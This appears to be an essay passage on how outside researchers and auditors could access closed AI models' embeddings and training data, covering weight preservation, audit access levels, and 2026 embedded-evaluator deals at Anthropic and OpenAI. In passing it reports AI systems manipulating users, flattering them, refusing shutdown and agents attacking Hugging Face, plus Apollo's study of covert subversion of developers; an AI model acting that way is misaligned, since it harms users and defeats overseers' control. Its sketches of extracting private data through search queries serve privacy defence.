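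That assessment is useful evidence, but it covered an earlier version and leaves out other harms. Families have sued OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. If it did, publishing the model would let people run it without any safeguards OpenAI had added. It would also let researchers look for the cause. They might want to compare versions from before and after an April 2025 update that made the model flatter its users, which OpenAI withdrew within days. The March version alone would not be enough for this comparison.

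In October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish only GPT-4o's finished weights and keep the training data, training process and internal tools private. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered the model obsolete enough to retire yet valuable enough to keep private forever. These positions are compatible because a model can have too few users to justify the cost of running it and still contain methods worth protecting, but OpenAI has not said which methods those are. 量子位 reported that the company had not responded to the campaigns, including the coalition's fallback request for a promise not to delete the model. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI continued to remove old models from its API, switching off several versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October.

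In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost step, and said that one downside of retiring models is the loss of research on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies. Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights or to keep the training data, which researchers would need to trace an old model's answers to particular documents.

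Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and to others who apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Researchers can therefore still test how Opus 3 behaves, but the API doesn't give them its embeddings or hidden states. Anthropic did not commit to keeping other retired models available because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number, though it hopes to make past models public again at some point (*Model deprecations*).

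xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone further and published old weights. In August 2025 it released Grok 2, which had been its top model the year before, under a licence that allows research but forbids using the model to train other large ones (The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*). Such a licence addresses the competitive worry on paper, though Anthropic's terms of service did not stop the distillation it complained about. xAI did not release Grok 2's training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*.

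Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and he confirmed the plan in February 2026 (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)). The release seems to have slipped, but the only evidence is weak: an undated summary of an online discussion titled *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, on the site 0dev. Still, Grok 2 shows that a company can judge a leading model safe to give away within about a year of replacing it.

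OpenAI has little reason left to keep GPT-3's embedding matrix secret. It published the largest GPT-3 model's width, 12,288, and number of layers in 2020, and the tokenizer is public. The matrix would contain about 618 million numbers, roughly 0.35 per cent of the model's 175 billion parameters. A competitor would learn at most rough token frequencies from it, and the model is now far behind those anyone can download. OpenAI would still have to spend staff time finding and checking the right version, and it might not want to set a precedent for newer models. It has a stronger reason to withhold the training data, which included two large collections of books, many of which will probably be in copyright for decades.

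## Access short of publication, and who receives it

OpenAI could have told Watkins how far " newcom" lies from the centroid of GPT-3's embeddings without sending him any rows of the matrix. Premise 4, that some form of access would meet the companies' reasons for withholding, depends on arrangements like this, in which the company answers a researcher's question without handing over the files. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted outsiders on new terms, but the purpose was to have their safety work assessed, not to open embeddings to study.

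### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what an auditor can see and do. They mainly contrast black-box access, white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a company built and uses its model. They also recognize many intermediate levels between black-box and white-box access, such as access to input embeddings.

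| Access | What the auditor gets | Embedding matrix? | Training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | No | No |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as input embeddings or probabilities | Sometimes | No |
| White-box | Weights, hidden states, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Yes | No |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, internal test results, data | No | Sometimes |

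Neither white-box nor outside-the-box access covers both embeddings and training data, so a company would have to open two separate sets of files to satisfy the researchers who study each.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but can't show that it doesn't. One of their examples is a chatbot that may tell conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear. By asking questions, an auditor can find cases of this or fail to find them. With hidden states, the auditor could train a classifier to tell which side the user is on. If no classifier managed it, the model would probably lack the information it needs to flatter people this way. That would be better evidence than a pile of harmless answers, though not proof, because the information might be there in a form the classifier can't extract. (Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research,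 which evaluates AI models for a living and stands to gain from deeper access.)

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because what an auditor observes that way is unambiguously the system's own behaviour. The company also needn't reveal proprietary technology, and the same test works on systems built in different ways and takes few resources to repeat.

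They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose a company claims that its model insults the user in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no insults in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An auditor who sees none can therefore accept the claim with about 95 per cent confidence, without access to the weights. But the test has a 97 per cent chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies. It would also almost certainly miss an insult that appears only when someone asks the model to repeat "?????-?????-".

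Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not always enough, and suggest adding log-probabilities or related open models in those cases. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about what an audit is for. An auditor checks a system against criteria fixed beforehand, while an interpretability researcher wants to know why the system behaves as it does. Rumbelow and Watkins found GPT-3's odd completions through OpenAI's ordinary interface, but that access was not enough to explain them.

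### What researchers need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined which kinds of access researchers use and which they lack, drawing on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models that the authors' own organisations had built, 9 used open models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on a commercial API alone. The sample started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how much of the field works inside companies. The absence of API-only interpretability papers is still informative, because five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did rely on an API alone.

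Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they took on. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Another wanted to know how training a model to please human raters changes behaviour that the training never targeted. Without the training data, that researcher couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour had developed by itself or had been in the training examples.

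Bucknall and Trager also quote an earlier study that does not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because it was unclear whether the two shared a base model. Anyone who wants to know whether instruction training caused " newcom" has a similar problem.

They propose a research API that would give vetted researchers more access than the commercial API does. Its core features would be logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models of different sizes, and information about the model and its training data. Stable versions would have kept Watkins's prompts working. But the list doesn't include embeddings or hidden states, so a company that adopted all of it still wouldn't have given him what he asked for.

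The interviewees disagreed about whether a service could safely offer access to a model's internals. One thought that researchers could map where a model stores a fact without seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought that any such service would reveal the number and size of the model's parts. Several also considered interpretability too immature for the largest models, which was reasonable in 2023. Anthropic has since run the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders are now limited more by access than by methods.

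### Running the analysis inside the company

Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that would let outsiders analyse a model's files without holding them. Applied to an embedding matrix or a training corpus, it could work like this:

1. The company hands out a mock version of the files, with the same layout as the real ones but invented contents.
2. The researcher writes a program and debugs it on the mock files.
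3. The researcher submits the program, with a description of what it will return.
4. A reviewer checks that the results won't give away too much, and the company runs the program on the real files.
5. The researcher receives the results and nothing else.

Giving researchers access to embeddings would cost a developer little. GPT-3's embedding matrix would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes a number, and a laptop could compute every token's distance from the centroid in seconds without running GPT-3. A service that offered hidden states would have to run the model on the same expensive hardware that serves paying customers.

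| Question | Files needed | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Does " newcom" have an unusual position among GPT-3's tokens? | Embedding matrix | Its rank among a few hundred ordinary tokens, by length and distance |
| Do token vectors contain first letters? | Embedding matrix, tokenizer | The accuracy of 26 linear probes |
| Was "volunte" a separate word in the training text? | Training data | A count, perhaps with short extracts |
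| Was a test question in the training text? | Training data | Yes or no |
| Which documents influenced an answer? | Training data, all the weights | A ranked list of documents |
| Does the model use the first letters that its vectors contain? | All the weights | Its answers after the researcher alters the vectors |

A service with only the matrix and the data could handle the first four questions. The others would need a running model, and influence functions would also need a lot of computing time.

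Results that seem harmless individually can together reveal something the company wants to protect. If the service returned the exact cosine similarity of any two tokens, a researcher could collect the roughly 12.5 million similarities among 5,000 tokens and arrange them in a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix. For a model as wide as GPT-J, the rank of that matrix would be at most 4,096, the model's hidden width, so the results could reveal the width. The company could prevent this by rounding the answers and limiting how many one person may request. Casper and colleagues similarly say that handing over a few weights is probably harmless, but that the products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. They want an impartial procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

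Searching the training data raises a privacy problem that is harder to solve. Someone who knew the words that come before a private telephone number could search for those words followed by each of the ten digits, keep the digit that matched, and repeat this for the next digit. A ten-digit number would take at most 100 searches. The company could refuse to report anything found in fewer than five documents, but a test question that appears only once would then look absent, and a higher threshold would hide more contamination.

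Premise 4 still looks strong for questions about the matrix. The three ranks for " newcom" would not help a competitor build a model or an attacker break one. The premise is weaker for the training data, because privacy rules would suppress some of the answers researchers want.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

A company can also bring the researcher to the files instead of offering a remote service. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts who visit sites. Both companies chose on-site access in 2026.

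On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see more than the public and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

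Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow subjects and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest tier of access. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, its publication rights are similar to those of the middle tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

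News reports conflict on whether METR is barred from seeing the architecture of Claude's models or only from publishing it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" only among the permitted redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's report, gives the same account. The fuller Reuters version that NDTV carried says METR may not see the architecture.

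The best evidence is Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes separate passages of Anthropic's announcement on what staff may share with METR and on the right to require redactions. Staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The restriction therefore applies to what METR may learn from staff, as well as to what it may publish. The early reports seem to have merged the two rules, which cover much the same categories.

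This matters for embedding research because the number of columns in an embedding matrix is the model's hidden width. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts hidden dimensions among the sensitive architectural details an evaluator could uncover. If Anthropic interprets its rule the same way, its staff can't give METR the matrix, raw hidden states, or complete logits for enough texts, because each would reveal the width. Yet METR's tools are supposed to be about as good as those of Anthropic's risk teams. Either the tools return summaries instead of vectors, or Anthropic doesn't apply the rule to something as basic as the width.

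A company could hide the width and still let outsiders study its token vectors. Choose a number *k* smaller than the width *d*, fill a table *R* with *d* rows and *k* columns of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and replace each token's vector with

*e*ᵢ′ = *e*ᵢ*R* / √*k*.

Squared distances between tokens stay the same on average, with a typical error of √(2/*k*) times the true value. With *k* = 2,000, distances would usually be accurate to within about 2 per cent, which is enough to show how close a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies to GPT-J's centroid. The rank of the new table would show only that the model is at least 2,000 wide. Some fine structure would be lost, and linear probes might become less accurate, but lengths, angles and nearest neighbours would stay accurate enough for most of what Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to do.

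A simpler solution would be for Anthropic to exempt the width from its rule, since a competitor would gain little from that number alone.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Depending on the assessment, they would receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" and other internal material, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably between assessors, according to the announcements that thezvi quotes.

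| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
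| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, studied from the inside | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings |

OpenAI offers assessors source code for training a model, which normally states the model's width and number of layers. An assessor who received it would therefore know the architecture, which Anthropic excludes from the access it offers. But OpenAI promises each item only where an assessment needs it, and Apollo's terms let the company withhold information to protect intellectual property, as Mother Jones points out. These announcements don't show which company's assessors see more of its models' internals.

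Goodfire comes closest to having the access that interpretability researchers want. Its staff will use Goodfire's software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. This requires hidden states or something derived from them, and the staff could presumably look at token embeddings too. However, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results, and thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, though OpenAI is still an important customer.

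Apollo comes closest to having access to training data. One claim it will test is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, and OpenAI has agreed to supply relevant training data and records of changes to the training. This resembles the question of whether Anthropic's shutdown-refusing assistant was imitating science fiction. Outsiders had to trust the company's account in that case, but Apollo will be able to read some of the training examples itself. Receiving only the relevant data is still a significant limit, because an assessor who receives a selection can't rule out that the explanation lies in the data they didn't receive.

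### Objections and replies

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say OpenAI's scheme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

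OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Apollo adds that it can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This safeguard is useful because readers would at least learn that something was missing, but it doesn't help with facts that no employee felt able to mention.

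Scope is a more serious limitation than Slack. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment was narrower. thezvi complains that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's assignment at Anthropic, by contrast, does cover the company's practices.

In both schemes, only the company chooses the evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but a regulator sends those examiners and the bank can't choose them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs adds a difference in size, saying that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black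 Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

Krell's worry has some recent support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI's offices, where they had six days in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

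Evaluators have nevertheless published criticism of companies that gave them access. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR drew on material Anthropic had not made public and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Publication terms also seem to be improving. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Anthropic gave up any such veto in October, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow redactions, but not because a finding is unwelcome.

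Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside AI companies. It says that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. An outsider who wants to know how a token's vector reached its current position would also need checkpoints from earlier in training.

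Companies have some reason to be careful about whom they admit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and, on another occasion, systematically probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents are a good reason to keep weights on the company's own machines, as both schemes appear to do, but a much weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor may talk to.

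### A question nobody planned

None of the five assessments in the table is about token embeddings, and the assessors were chosen for their work on the safety of current models. If OpenAI had already had such a scheme in January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins, who had no agreement with the company, would have had to persuade an assessor that " newcom" was worth some time. The calculation would have taken minutes, but the assessor would have needed permission to open a file outside the agreed scope and then to publish what it contained.

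A remote service would have suited Rumbelow and Watkins better, even though it requires researchers to say in advance what the program will compute. They had already made their accidental discovery in models whose files are public, so by the time they needed the closed model's embedding matrix, they could have written their question in a few lines.

The researchers would have needed more than one attempt. Their first finding about the neighbours of " newcom" in the open models, for instance, did not hold up when they checked it again. If a service had taken two months to approve each request, a correction that took an afternoon would have been delayed by months. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-3 models in January 2024 would also have ended any follow-up on those models' behaviour.

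Who decides on access requests matters as much as how quickly they are decided. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh each project's benefits against its drawbacks, with the most sensitive access going to the most trusted researchers. They recommend giving each project only the minimum access it needs. That rule is sensible for a well-defined measurement, and investigating " newcom" would need very little access. But a board would probably judge projects partly by their importance, and in early 2023 a request to find out why a chatbot says "newcom" might not have looked important. Letting anyone run low-risk analyses, such as computing ranks and rounded distances from a retired model's embeddings, would avoid that judgement.

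Embedded assessors could do something similar by reserving part of their time for questions from outside. Nothing in the published terms suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has arranged this. Premise 4 is well supported as a claim about what companies could offer, but the access they currently offer serves a few organisations with agreed assignments.

### What the law can compel

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks or, if the provider's documents are not enough, to check whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever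 is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

The wording is broad enough to cover an analysis of the embedding matrix, although it doesn't mention embeddings. The Commission would have to show a need for the analysis, which rules out most interpretability research. A study of under-trained tokens might qualify if the tokens let users get past a model's safeguards, but not if it was motivated only by curiosity about a token like " newcom". Independent researchers can't use the power themselves, but they could take their evidence to the Act's scientific panel, whose experts can alert the Commission to a systemic risk. An alert might lead to an evaluation. This route would not have helped Watkins, because the Act's obligations for general-purpose models started in August 2025, long after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.

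The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, which they suggest for models with a step change in capabilities. They match these levels to phrases in the Code, but this is their own interpretation, and a company could meet the lowest level without sharing any embeddings. Their scheme also covers how long evaluators get. They note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's four months at OpenAI were a considerable improvement on that.

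Illinois requires audits, and how much access such a law gives auditors depends on what they have to check. To check whether a company followed its own safety plan, an auditor needs records and interviews, and perhaps some tests of the model, but not an embedding matrix. As Cen and Alur describe it, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent auditor to test each tool every year for unequal effects on different groups, and requires the employer to publish a summary. The auditor can run that test using only the tool's decisions, without access to its internals.

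Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to what an independent researcher would want. It governs large online platforms and search engines, and Cen and Alur note that it gives researchers special access to data and systems so that they can examine matters regulators may not have thought of. Researchers still have to apply, and their projects must concern systemic risks to the public. The AI Act contains no such right. A similar right for language models could let a researcher request a measurement of a model's embeddings or a search of its training data, without the company or a regulator choosing the question.
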